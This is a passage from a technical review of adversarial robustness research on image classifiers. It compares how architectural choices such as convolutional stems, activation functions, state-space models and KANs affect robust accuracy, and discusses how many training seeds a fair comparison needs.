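Singh and colleagues tested the first stage on newer networks. They replaced the separate patches of ConvNeXt-T and the transformer ViT-S with a few overlapping convolutional layers and repeated the comparison at each step of their improved recipe. All the training used ℓ∞ perturbations, but the team also tested two kinds that the networks had never met, ℓ2 and ℓ1. An ℓ1 limit applies to the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The table shows how many points of accuracy under AutoAttack the convolutional first stage added:

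| Recipe (each row adds to the one above) | ConvNeXt-T, ℓ∞ | ConvNeXt-T, ℓ2 | ConvNeXt-T, ℓ1 | ViT-S, ℓ∞ | ViT-S, ℓ2 | ViT-S, ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial weights, 50 epochs | 0.5 | 11.3 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| Initial weights from ordinary training | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 12.6 | 10.6 |
| Heavy augmentation | 1.0 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| 300 epochs | 0.9 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 11.6 |

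ConvNeXt's gains on the familiar kind of attack are only 25 to 50 of the 5,000 test images, so any one of them would be doubtful on its own. Most of its gains on unfamiliar attacks are around 500 images. A third architecture, halfway between the other two, also improved at every step, by 1.7 to 3.6 points on ℓ∞ attacks and by at least 7.9 points on the others.

All the networks in the first row started from random weights. Elsewhere in the table, the networks with convolutional first stages had an extra 100 epochs of ordinary training before adversarial training began, which may make those comparisons unfair.

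The benefit is smaller in larger networks. In ConvNeXt-B, which has three times as many weights as ConvNeXt-T, the convolutional first stage added only 0.04 points on ℓ∞, 1.5 on ℓ2 and 1.1 on ℓ1. In ViT-B, it added more than 2 points on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but lowered the ℓ1 result by 1.9. Singh and colleagues don't know why the first stage has such a large effect on robustness to unfamiliar attacks, so it's hard to predict which other networks would benefit.

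A change that improves one kind of robustness may not improve another. Some of Bai's team later found that large patches and fewer activation layers improved ResNet on out-of-distribution images. But Peng and colleagues found that, under attack, separate patches did worse than overlapping ones, and keeping only one of the three activations in each ResNet-50 block lowered accuracy from 30.6% to an average of 24.8%.

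### Why do results on squeeze-and-excitation disagree?

Huang and colleagues found that squeeze-and-excitation blocks lowered PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.62 points, from 57.49% to 56.87%. On ImageNet, the same kind of block raised the accuracy of Peng and colleagues' ResNet-50 by 2.05 points.

Peng and colleagues blame the reduction ratio, r. The block compresses the channel averages by this factor between its two small layers, so with 64 channels and r = 4 it keeps 16 numbers. Huang and colleagues had tested the standard block only with r = 16, while the ImageNet network used r = 4. To check this explanation, Peng and colleagues trained WideResNet-22-10 on CIFAR-10 with several ratios. AutoAttack accuracy was 48.38% without the block, 49.13% with r = 4, 48.89% with r = 16 and 47.44% with r = 64.

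A high ratio does seem to be harmful in this network, but it can't fully explain the disagreement, because Peng and colleagues still found a gain of 0.51 points under AutoAttack and 0.40 under PGD at r = 16, the ratio that Huang and colleagues used. Huang and colleagues' network was also about ten times as large, had a different kind of block and was trained with TRADES instead of standard adversarial training. Any of these differences could matter, and effects of about half a point are also small enough for seed variance to play a part. Pang and colleagues' comparison doesn't resolve the disagreement either, since SENet-18, a ResNet-18 with squeeze-and-excitation blocks, led the plain version by only 21 images under AutoAttack.

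Huang and colleagues suspect that the block turns some channels up or down too much. They added a shortcut around it. If x is a channel's values and s the block's factor for it, between 0 and 1, the two versions give

$$\text{standard: } s\,x\qquad\qquad\text{with shortcut: } x+s\,x=(1+s)\,x$$

Unlike the standard block, which can almost erase a channel, the new version can't reduce one at all. With the shortcut, the block raised PGD accuracy by 0.28 to 0.49 points, and the highest ratio, r = 64, did about as well as r = 16. These results fit the team's explanation but don't prove it.

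### Why do results on smooth activations disagree?

The disagreement over activation functions involves larger effects. On ImageNet, GELU raised the PGD accuracy of Peng and colleagues' ResNet-50 by 2.53 points, and it raised AutoAttack accuracy by 9 points in Bai and colleagues' experiment. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues found that GELU lowered ResNet-18's PGD accuracy from 53.58% to 52.21%. Smoothness alone can't explain the drop, because Softplus is also smooth and reached 54.30%.

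The training recipe seems to matter as much as the dataset. Huang and colleagues tuned weight decay separately for each activation function. ReLU usually did at least as well as the smooth functions with their 100-epoch recipe, but SiLU did better with 400 epochs, larger batches and weight averaging.

They also found that smooth functions work well only if weight decay leaves certain numbers alone. Before each activation, the network standardizes the values in a channel and multiplies them by a learned scale, γ. Weight decay normally shrinks γ. For ReLU, this makes the output smaller but doesn't change its shape, because max(0, γx) = γ max(0, x). SiLU behaves differently. With an adjustable sharpness α (ordinary SiLU has α = 1),

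$$f_\alpha(x)=\frac{x}{1+e^{-\alpha x}},\qquad f_\alpha(\gamma x)=\gamma f_{\alpha\gamma}(x)$$

Shrinking γ therefore has the same effect as making the bend in the function gentler. If γ is small enough, the function is almost a straight line over the values it receives, and the layer loses much of its ability to represent complicated patterns. This could explain why smooth functions are so sensitive to weight decay.

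More recent work suggests that the sharpness of the bend itself matters. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three families of smooth functions, including the SiLU family above, and varied α from 1 to 50 in each. They measured sharpness by the maximum second derivative, which is α/4, α/2 or α, depending on the family. The three families gave quite different robust accuracies at the same α, but almost the same accuracies at the same maximum second derivative when it was below 15. Robustness was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10.

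Yu and colleagues found the same range with WideResNet-28-10, with two other training methods and on CIFAR-100. They trained only one network for each setting, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. But the overall pattern doesn't depend on any single run, since the first experiment alone included 150 networks.

They propose that a gentle bend limits what the network can represent, while a very sharp one makes the loss change abruptly when the weights change. Earlier work had linked such abrupt changes to poor performance on new images. They measured this abruptness and found it was lowest in the same range of α where robustness was highest. This supports the explanation, but changing α affects both quantities at once, so the result doesn't show that one causes the other.

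The result also helps explain the disagreement. Ordinary SiLU has a maximum second derivative of 0.5 and GELU about 0.8, both far below the best range. ReLU has a sharp corner, which puts it above the range. Since neither kind falls within the range, which does better could easily depend on the training recipe. The best functions in the SiLU family, with α between 8 and 20, look like ReLU with a slightly rounded corner.

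### What the surviving effects have in common

The effects that have held up best amount to several points in at least some settings and recur when the recipe or dataset changes. The advantage of deep, narrow networks has the widest support. Gowal and colleagues found it at equal training time, Huang and colleagues at equal FLOPs, and Peng and colleagues at a nearly equal number of weights, so it doesn't depend on one definition of a fair budget. The explanation that a lower Lipschitz constant causes the gain is less secure, because none of these comparisons establishes it.

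The convolutional first stage has the largest effect, seen with unfamiliar attacks on small networks, but its cause is unknown. The explanation for activation functions has passed a more demanding test, because it correctly predicted that three families of functions would behave alike at the same sharpness. The evidence is weakest for squeeze-and-excitation, whose effects on CIFAR-10 are small and change sign between studies.

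A useful explanation predicts when an effect should appear or disappear. If GELU did worse than ReLU in Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 because its bend was too gentle, a sharper version should close the 1.37-point gap under the same recipe. If the gap remains, the sharpness of the bend didn't cause it.

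## Why do tests of state-space models and KANs disagree?

Many teams have adversarially trained convolutional networks and vision transformers, but there is much less work on newer designs such as state-space models and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs). Soon after these two appeared, researchers claimed that they were more robust. Some tests support those claims and others contradict them.

### State-space models under tiny perturbations

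A state-space model reads its input as a sequence and keeps a running summary of what it has read. If x_t is the input at step t and h_t the summary, each step computes

$$h_t=\bar A\,h_{t-1}+\bar B\,x_t,\qquad y_t=C\,h_t$$

Here Ā determines how much of the old summary is kept, B̄ determines how the new input changes it, and C turns the updated summary into the output y_t. The model calculates Ā from a fixed matrix A and a step size Δ. In the version called Mamba, B̄, C and Δ all depend on the current input. VMamba applies Mamba to images by scanning the patches in four directions.

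Du, Li and Xu (2024), in *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification*, compared VMamba with Swin, a transformer of similar layout and clean accuracy. They used ImageNet and no adversarial training. The attacks were FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and PGD with five steps, both at 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet limit. Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, ran PGD at several limits. The table shows VMamba's lead over Swin in percentage points:

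| Network size | Du and colleagues, FGSM, 1/255 | Du and colleagues, PGD, 1/255 | Malik and colleagues, PGD, 1/255 | Malik and colleagues, PGD, 2/255 | Malik and colleagues, PGD, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 14.8 | 21.0 | 11.4 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Small | 7.5 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Base | 4.1 | 12.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

At 1/255, VMamba's lead over Swin shrinks in both studies as the networks grow, mainly because Swin gains more from size. In Du and colleagues' PGD test, Swin's accuracy rises from 7.3% for the tiny version to 21.6% for the base version, while VMamba's rises from 28.3% to 33.8%. At 4/255, all 16 undefended networks that Malik and colleagues tested fall below 1% accuracy.

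Some of the larger PGD leads are probably overstated. Du and colleagues also ran PGD while treating one parameter at a time as a constant when they computed the gradient. This changes the attack but not the network, so a lower score means a better attack. Treating Δ as a constant lowered VMamba-B's score from 33.8% to 23.2%. The team concludes that Δ protects the network, but the result also means that the ordinary gradient weakened the attack and that true robust accuracy is at most 23.2%. With that score, VMamba-B's lead over Swin-B would be 1.6 points instead of 12.2, although a better attack might lower Swin-B's score too. For VMamba-T, treating Δ as a constant made the attack weaker, so this test gives no reason to doubt its 21-point lead.

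Ignoring A could not have changed the result, because A is the same for every image and the gradient with respect to the image doesn't pass through it. The team instead takes the lack of change as a sign that PGD can't estimate A's gradient.

FGSM is even less reliable at larger perturbation limits. At 8/255, Malik and colleagues measured 42.9% accuracy for VMamba-T and 28.9% for Swin-T under FGSM, but PGD reduced almost every network to about zero. Nearly all of that 14-point lead therefore comes from images for which an adversarial perturbation exists but FGSM's single step failed to find it.

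The two studies also disagree about the effect of cutting an image into pieces and shuffling them. Du and colleagues found VMamba more sensitive to this than Swin, while Malik and colleagues found it generally less sensitive. The number of pieces explains part of the disagreement. In Malik and colleagues' test, VMamba-T was slightly ahead with up to 32 pieces, but Swin-T led by 2.9 points with 64 and by 10.3 with 256. The number of pieces can't explain all of it, because Du and colleagues saw the smaller VMamba models fall behind with far fewer pieces.

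### Why leads among undefended networks carry over poorly

A large lead in accuracy at a perturbation limit of 1/255 can reflect a small difference in tolerance. In Malik and colleagues' test, VMamba-T scores 24.0% at that limit and Swin-T scores 12.6%. VMamba-T scores 5.2% at 2/255, so its accuracy falls to 12.6% somewhere between the two limits. At equal accuracy, the limit for VMamba-T is therefore less than 1/255 higher than the limit for Swin-T.

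At 4/255, nearly all robustness comes from adversarial training, so the ranking depends on how much each design gains from it, which the scores of undefended models don't measure. The transformer DeiT-S, for example, gained almost nothing until Bai and colleagues changed its augmentation schedule.

Malik and colleagues adversarially trained some networks by fine-tuning ImageNet-pretrained versions with the TRADES loss. Against a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255, VMamba did best on Imagenette, a small dataset of larger photographs, with Swin close behind. On CIFAR-10, the plain vision transformer beat VMamba. The team points out that CIFAR-10 images give VMamba far fewer patches to scan.

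There is still a case for testing undefended networks. Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026) argue in *NERO-Net* that adversarial training hides what the architecture contributes. Using only ordinary training, they ran an evolutionary search to design a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, which reached 93% clean accuracy and 47% under FGSM. They chose FGSM partly because they expected stronger attacks to reduce every candidate's accuracy to near zero, leaving the search nothing to select on. After adversarial training, the network scored about 40% under AutoAttack, compared with 48.51% for Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18. The two teams used different recipes, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it does show that a high FGSM score before adversarial training doesn't guarantee a strong network after it.

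### What adversarial training does to state-space models

Qi, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models*, adversarially trained five kinds of state-space model from scratch. On CIFAR-10, each network had four layers and read the image one pixel at a time, as a sequence of 1,024 steps. The table gives robust accuracy at about 8/255 for standard adversarial training and for TRADES:

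| Model | Main feature | Standard, PGD-10 | Standard, AutoAttack | TRADES, PGD-10 | TRADES, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | Fixed parameters | 36.19% | 30.90% | 36.00% | 30.55% |
| DSS | Fixed parameters, simpler matrix | 37.31% | 31.65% | 37.44% | 32.55% |
| S5 | Fixed parameters, no separate linear layers | 31.49% | 28.89% | 31.34% | 26.56% |
| Mega | Fixed parameters plus attention | 40.53% | 25.79% | 43.65% | 37.50% |
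| Mamba | Input-dependent parameters | 35.98% | 33.07% | 34.84% | 29.87% |

Qi and colleagues conclude that attention helps most and that input-dependent parameters don't help. The first conclusion holds with TRADES, where Mega, which uses attention, ranks first under both attacks. With standard training, Mega ranks first under PGD-10 but last under AutoAttack. The effect of input-dependent parameters is unclear, because Mamba, which has them, ranks first under AutoAttack with standard training but behind S4 and DSS with TRADES.

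The team also attributes robust overfitting to attention, citing a 9.85-point drop in Mega's PGD-10 score between its best checkpoint and the end of standard training. Under AutoAttack, the two checkpoints differ by only 0.53 points. If the table is right, PGD-10 greatly overstated the best checkpoint's robustness, and most of the apparent overfitting is due to that overestimate disappearing by the end of training. This is more likely because the team picked the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 score on the test set, which favours checkpoints where PGD happens to fail.

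PGD-10 failed even more clearly on the handwritten digits of MNIST. After standard adversarial training, S4 classified 99.92% of images correctly under PGD-10 but only 53.26% of unaltered ones. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so PGD-10 must have failed on many images. AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy to 0.26%.

Qi and colleagues explain their results by the way errors accumulate. A change to one pixel enters the running summary and affects later outputs. For models with fixed parameters, they derive a lower limit on the resulting error. That limit depends on the parameters, however, so training can reduce it, perhaps at the cost of a weaker response to the real image. For Mamba, they argue that the error could grow without bound because the formula for B̄ divides by ΔA, which approaches zero as Δ does. With single numbers in place of matrices, the formula is

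$$\bar b=\frac{e^{\Delta a}-1}{\Delta a}\,\Delta b$$

The numerator shrinks as fast as the denominator, so the fraction approaches 1 and b̄ approaches zero. The argument therefore fails, although the team did find that after TRADES training, Mamba's state-space layers increased the difference between clean and attacked features more than 40-fold.

The most useful result came from adding a small module that rescales the state-space layer's output, which is what the researchers think attention does. They tested it on S4 and DSS with three activation functions, using both standard training and TRADES, and it raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 11 of the 12 combinations. With TRADES, the best version of DSS reached 37.56%, matching Mega.

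None of this contradicts VMamba's early lead over Swin. Qi and colleagues tested small networks that read single pixels, while VMamba scans two-dimensional patches.

### Conflicting studies of KANs

An ordinary layer multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds the results and applies a fixed activation function σ. A KAN layer learns a separate function for every connection and adds their outputs:

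$$\text{ordinary: } y_j=\sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}x_i\Big)\qquad\qquad \text{KAN: } y_j=\sum_i \phi_{ij}(x_i)$$

Each φ is usually a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024) suggest in *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that building a network from many simple curves could make its output change less abruptly, and so make the network harder to fool.

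Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *KAN-Robust-Bench*, summarize six earlier studies. Besides Alter and colleagues' paper, these are by teams led by Ostanin, Djosic, Ibrahum and Dong, all from 2024, and by Schumacher, from 2025. A dash means that the summary doesn't give the detail:

| Study | Data | Sizes matched | Attacks | Adversarial training | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ostanin and colleagues | MNIST | – | FGSM, PGD | – | Ordinary network |
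| Djosic and colleagues | MNIST | – | FGSM, PGD | – | Ordinary network under FGSM, two KAN variants under PGD |
| Ibrahum and colleagues | Three sets of traffic signs | – | FGSM, repeated FGSM, C&W | Yes | Ordinary network in plain form, KAN in "mixer" form |
| Dong and colleagues | Time series | – | PGD | – | KAN |
| Schumacher and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | – | FGSM, PGD | Yes | – |
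| Alter and colleagues | Six image datasets | Yes, within 10% | Seven attacks and AutoAttack | With and without | Mixed without, KAN with |

The summary doesn't include the number of seeds for any of these studies, and neither does Alter and colleagues' description of their setup, so variation between seeds could explain any of the smaller differences.

The conflicting results on KANs may come from the type of network tested. Ostanin and colleagues' result agrees with Alter and colleagues' finding that small and medium fully connected KANs do worse than ordinary networks under PGD on MNIST. Convolutional KANs, which Ostanin and colleagues didn't include in their comparison, did better than ordinary convolutional networks on the same dataset.

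Djosic and colleagues used the same dataset and networks under both attacks, so the choice of attack explains the reversal in their rankings, but not which ranking to believe. The two KAN variants that did best under PGD, built from Fourier series and Chebyshev polynomials, did badly under random noise. One possible reason is gradient masking, since rapidly oscillating functions can give an attack a misleading gradient. Another is that the noise was much larger than the PGD perturbations.

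It is also unclear whether a fair comparison should match networks by parameter count or by width. Each connection in Alter and colleagues' fully connected KANs has ten parameters, so their small KAN has a hidden layer of 64 units, while the ordinary network with the same number of parameters has 640. At equal width, the KAN would have about ten times as many parameters.

Their results without adversarial training depend on the attack and the dataset. On MNIST, the large fully connected KAN led by 28 points under FGSM, trailed by 3 under PGD and scored zero under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced all six convolutional networks to zero, so its results can't be used to rank them.

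The adversarially trained networks show a more consistent pattern. On CIFAR-10, convolutional KANs led at all three sizes:

| Size | KAN, PGD | Ordinary network, PGD | KAN's lead, PGD | KAN's lead, Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31.29% | 23.68% | 7.6 points | 3.6 points |
| Medium | 34.61% | 21.48% | 13.1 points | 8.0 points |
| Large | 35.56% | 25.02% | 10.5 points | 7.2 points |

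These results are the best evidence so far that KANs can be more robust than ordinary networks. The gaps are too large to be sampling error, and the KANs also lead under an attack that doesn't use gradients. But Alter and colleagues don't report AutoAttack results for these networks, and their ordinary networks are weak. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 scored 53.58% under PGD-10, more than twice what those networks scored. Alter and colleagues also trained for only 20 epochs, and their medium-sized ordinary network did worse than the small one. The KANs may lead only because they learn faster under this recipe, in which case longer training would shrink the lead.

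Some findings remain unexplained. Ibrahum and colleagues found that KAN layers made a mixer, which alternately combines patches and channels, more robust but made a plain network less robust, with the same data and attacks. Alter and colleagues found that higher-degree splines made small and medium KANs more robust, while low-degree splines worked well in large ones. Smoothness alone does not obviously explain why the effect would reverse with size.

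### What the 2026 benchmark adds

Meymani and Razavi-Far tested three KAN designs under common attacks. KAN-Mixers is a mixer with KAN layers, KANICE combines convolutions with KAN layers, and PoolKANNeXt resembles ConvNeXt. The table shows the adversarially trained versions, with almost the same perturbation limit for both attacks:

| Network | Epochs | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD, 50 steps | SVHN, PGD, 50 steps |
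|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoolKANNeXt | 30 | 64.04% | 54.61% | 63.03% |
| KANICE | 200 | 63.28% | 37.99% | 51.00% |
| KAN-Mixers | 50 | 54.85% | 41.38% | 68.90% |

KANICE almost ties for first under FGSM but comes last under PGD, which is a good reason to distrust earlier KAN results that rely on FGSM. The ranking also changes between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where KAN-Mixers wins by almost 6 points.

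Each score is an average over five runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied. The networks were also trained for different numbers of epochs, with different batch sizes and learning rates, so these differences may partly explain the ranking.

The benchmark can't show whether KANs are more robust than ordinary networks, because it compares KANs only with each other. It also can't show whether the KAN layers matter in these three designs. PoolKANNeXt's high score could come from the convolutional layout it shares with ConvNeXt, and testing that would require an otherwise identical network with ordinary layers.

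Its results for C&W, an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, also look unreliable. The undefended KAN-Mixers kept 72% accuracy on SVHN under C&W and 25% under PGD. The paper lists no limit on the size of the C&W perturbations, and an attack without a limit should eventually fool an undefended network on nearly every image.

### Robustness without adversarial training?

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) make a much stronger claim in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*. They report that their network, trained without any adversarial examples, reaches 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The top network on the RobustBench leaderboard, which was trained adversarially, reaches 73.71%.

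The new design replaces ordinary units with simulated oscillators. Each has a direction, which it updates over several steps based on the image and its neighbours' directions. The team proposes that neighbours will pull a disturbed oscillator back into alignment. They first train the network without labels to predict one altered view of an image from another, then train it to classify in the usual way.

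The oscillators start in random directions, so the same picture can produce different outputs. The team therefore used a version of AutoAttack for random classifiers, which averages the gradient over 20 draws. The team acknowledges that the score isn't directly comparable with those on the leaderboard.

The paper lists several further checks:

- PGD with 10 to 100 steps and five restarts, which can reveal that a shorter search was too weak.
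- Square Attack, which avoids gradients, although random outputs make it harder for the attack to tell whether a change helped.
- Perturbations made for a ResNet-50. These often fail on a very different network anyway, so surviving them is weak evidence.
- Gaussian noise, which tests stability but doesn't search for a harmful change.
- Five separately trained models, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.76 points. As with Rafid and Sandu's feedback loop, a small spread doesn't show that the attack was strong enough.

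Habibi and colleagues also evaluate a version with fixed starting directions, which is a useful check because standard AutoAttack applies to it directly. Apart from the averaging, none of the listed attacks is designed around the oscillators. An attack designed around them matters because unusual components can mask gradients, as Xiao, Zhong and Zheng's activation function did.

The team's comparisons show that the oscillators, not pretraining alone, produce the high score. The oscillator network scores 64.98% without pretraining, while a standard ResNet with pretraining scores close to zero. But these comparisons can't distinguish real robustness from gradient masking, since the oscillators could produce either.

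The effect also depends on the number of dimensions in each oscillator's direction. Raising it from the default two to four improves clean accuracy but sharply reduces robust accuracy. The team interprets this as evidence that robustness requires particular dynamics. It could also mean that the attack works properly only on the four-dimensional version, because changing the dimension changes the gradient it follows.

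## What evidence does a claim of greater robustness need?

A team that wants to show that one architecture is more robust than another has to decide how many networks of each to train. The right number depends on the size of the gap in robustness and on how much scores vary between random seeds.

### How many runs does each design need?

Let s be the standard deviation between seeds, d the true gap between the two architectures and n the number of runs of each. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of s√(2/n), and it is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors isn't big enough to rely on, because half of all measured differences would fall below it. In a bell curve, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the mean. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap must therefore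 be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors:

$$d=2.80\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n=2\times 2.80^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2\approx 15.7\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

*Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes, gives the same formula. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used it with a 90% chance of detection instead of 80%. Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many runs.

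The formula treats s as known. In practice, researchers estimate it from the same few runs, which makes the test harder to pass. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* recommends an exact calculation for groups smaller than about 30. A simpler correction, which *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* credits to the statisticians Snedecor and Cochran, is to add one to each group. The table uses s = 0.3 points, close to the average spread in Ye and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results:

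| True gap | Runs per design, formula | Runs per design, corrected and rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 35.3 | 37 |
| 0.3 points | 15.7 | 17 |
| 0.38 points | 9.8 | 11 |
| 0.5 points | 5.7 | 7 |
| 1 point | 1.4 | 3 |

The exact calculation gives the same numbers as the last column. The correction matters most for large gaps. Two runs of each design would detect a 1-point gap only about 45% of the time, even though they look sufficient.

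Papers on adversarial training often use three seeds. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* works through the test for two sets of three measurements. Because the test has only four degrees of freedom, the difference must exceed 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.3 points, the threshold is 0.68 points. The test would then detect a true gap of 0.92 points about 80% of the time, but a true gap of 0.38 points only about 22% of the time. Studies that detected the smaller gap would also tend to exaggerate it, since a measured difference usually has to be well above 0.38 points to pass the test.

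All these numbers depend on s. If it were 0.12 points, as in Wang and colleagues' five runs of a smaller network, three runs of each design would be enough for a gap of 0.38. But Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) point out in *How Many Random Seeds?* that small pilot studies tend to underestimate the spread. In one of their examples, a comparison needs 17 runs per method, but a team whose five pilot runs underestimated the spread by 40% would plan only 7. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, which is more than the whole experiment would need for most of the gaps in the table.

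Small samples can also make identical algorithms look different. Colas and colleagues compared two sets of five runs in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031), even though both sets came from the same algorithm with the same settings. A 5% test should produce such false alarms one time in 20. When they repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups, the false alarm rate with five runs per group was somewhat above 5% for a t-test and about 10% for the bootstrap, another common method.

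### What more seeds can't fix

Averaging over more seeds makes the first term below smaller but leaves the second unchanged:

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{2s^2}{n}+\frac{v}{N}$$

N is again the number of test images, and v is the variance, from image to image, of the difference between the two designs' success rates. A design's success rate on an image is how often it would get that image right if it were trained thousands of times. If one design succeeds on a certain photograph in 80% of runs and the other in 60%, the difference for that photograph is 20 percentage points.

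Nobody seems to have measured their standard deviation for these designs, so suppose it is 20 percentage points. With 10,000 images, the second term contributes a standard error of 0.20 points. With s = 0.3 and 16 runs of each design, the seeds contribute only 0.11 points. Even with unlimited runs, the 95% margin would be ±0.39 points, so a lead of 0.38 points could still be due to the choice of images.

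Ten networks tested on 10,000 images therefore don't provide 100,000 independent results. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on choosing which images to label, makes this point about its own adversarial tests, which used the same 5,000 images for all six seeds. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls the mistake of treating such results as independent pseudoreplication, and suggests reducing each run to one number before calculating an interval. The interval then correctly reflects the spread between seeds, but it applies only to the test images that all the runs shared.

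### Picking the best of several results

A larger number of runs can even make a comparison worse if researchers report only the best one. For the best of k equally good runs to score x, one run has to score x and the other k − 1 have to score less. If scores follow a bell curve with density φ and cumulative probability Φ, the best run is on average

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

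standard deviations above the mean. This is 1.16 for five runs, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. With s = 0.3, the best of ten runs is about 0.46 points above average. A team that compared it with a single run of an equally good rival would on average report a lead larger than the 38-image one.

Choosing among checkpoints or variants of a design by their test scores has the same effect. The bias is usually smaller for checkpoints, because neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so chance tends to raise or lower their scores together.

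The top model on a leaderboard is also selected for its high score, from about a hundred models in the case of CIFAR-10, so that score is likely to be somewhat too high. This can put a new design at a disadvantage, because it has to beat a score that was partly luck. A paper that tests many variants will also find more false positives, because one in twenty tests of useless changes will be significant at the 5% level. A standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

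Choosing a network on one set of images and reporting its results on another gives an unbiased score. Le and Cao object to training several networks and keeping the one with the highest certified robustness, because this treats the seed as a setting to tune on the test data. The proofs for the chosen network are still valid for the images tested, but the share of those images certified is a biased estimate of the share for new images. Their MNIST results suggest that selecting a network would still help on new images, since networks that did well on one half of the images also did well on the other.

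### Varying more than the seed

A new seed changes only some of the arbitrary choices in an experiment. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each choice matters on five tasks, including image classification on CIFAR-10, image segmentation and two language tasks.

For each task, the team varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, and kept everything else fixed. The sources were the sample of data, the augmentation, the initial weights, the order of the training examples and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. To vary the sample of data, they pooled the available examples, drew a new training set at random and tested on examples left out of it. They also repeated the search for good training settings 20 times with each of three search methods.

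The sample of data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. The hyperparameter search caused about as much variance as the initial weights on average, so two teams that tune the same architecture equally hard can get different scores by luck. None of the five tasks involved adversarial attacks, and the relative sizes of these effects could differ for robust accuracy.

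These results affect how much a team gains from extra runs. If a single score has variance V and the scores of any two runs have correlation ρ, the average of k runs has variance

$$\frac{V}{k}+\frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V$$

Runs are correlated if they share a choice that happens to be good or bad for the architecture, such as a learning rate or training set. If each run has variance V and each pair of runs has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean of k runs approaches ρV as k grows, which is what 1/ρ independent runs would give. With ρ = 0.5, the mean of a hundred runs is no more precise than the mean of two independent ones.

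When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the initial weights, the average of 100 runs was at best about as accurate as the average of two fully independent runs. When they varied the data sample, 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 10 independent ones, depending on the task. Varying everything except the hyperparameter search worked best, making 100 runs equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent ones. Varying more choices makes individual scores more scattered, but it makes their average more accurate because the runs no longer share the same chance effects.

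Repeating the search for every run would be better still, but a hundred runs took 1,070 hours that way, compared with 21 hours using a single search. In adversarial training, it would take little extra compute to vary the order and augmentation of the images, the starting points for PGD and the selection of synthetic images. Varying the test images is harder, because the results would no longer be comparable with published scores.

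### How often should the better design win?

Bouthillier and colleagues also propose a criterion for calling method A better than method B. They run both methods several times and count how often A wins to estimate P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher in a single comparison, with a 95% interval. A passes if the whole interval is above 0.5 and its upper end is above 0.75. The first condition guards against differences due to chance, and the second rejects advantages that are too small to matter.

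For scores that follow a bell curve with the same spread,

$$P(A>B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

A probability of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95s, or about 0.29 points if s = 0.3. A true gap of 0.38 points would give a probability of 0.81. To limit both false alarms and missed improvements to 5%, the team recommends 29 runs of each method.

In simulations based on the five tasks, comparing single runs missed about 75% of meaningful improvements and gave false alarms about 10% of the time. The new criterion missed about 30% and gave false alarms about 5% of the time.

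The criterion has two weaknesses. An interval from 0.51 to 0.76 passes, even though the true probability could be barely above one half. Passing also depends on the size of the gap relative to the variation between runs. If the scores of two designs varied by only 0.03 percentage points between runs, a lead of 0.03 points would pass, although it amounts to only three test images on CIFAR-10, so it makes sense to report the gap in percentage points as well.

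### Do seeds test the architecture at all?

Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, raises a more basic objection to comparing averages over seeds. If a researcher wants to compare the best network that each architecture can produce, networks trained with random seeds are mostly second-best attempts. If the aim is to compare the whole family of networks that each architecture can produce with different settings, changing only the seed samples a "small biased slice" of that family, because the learning rate, weight decay and all other settings stay the same.

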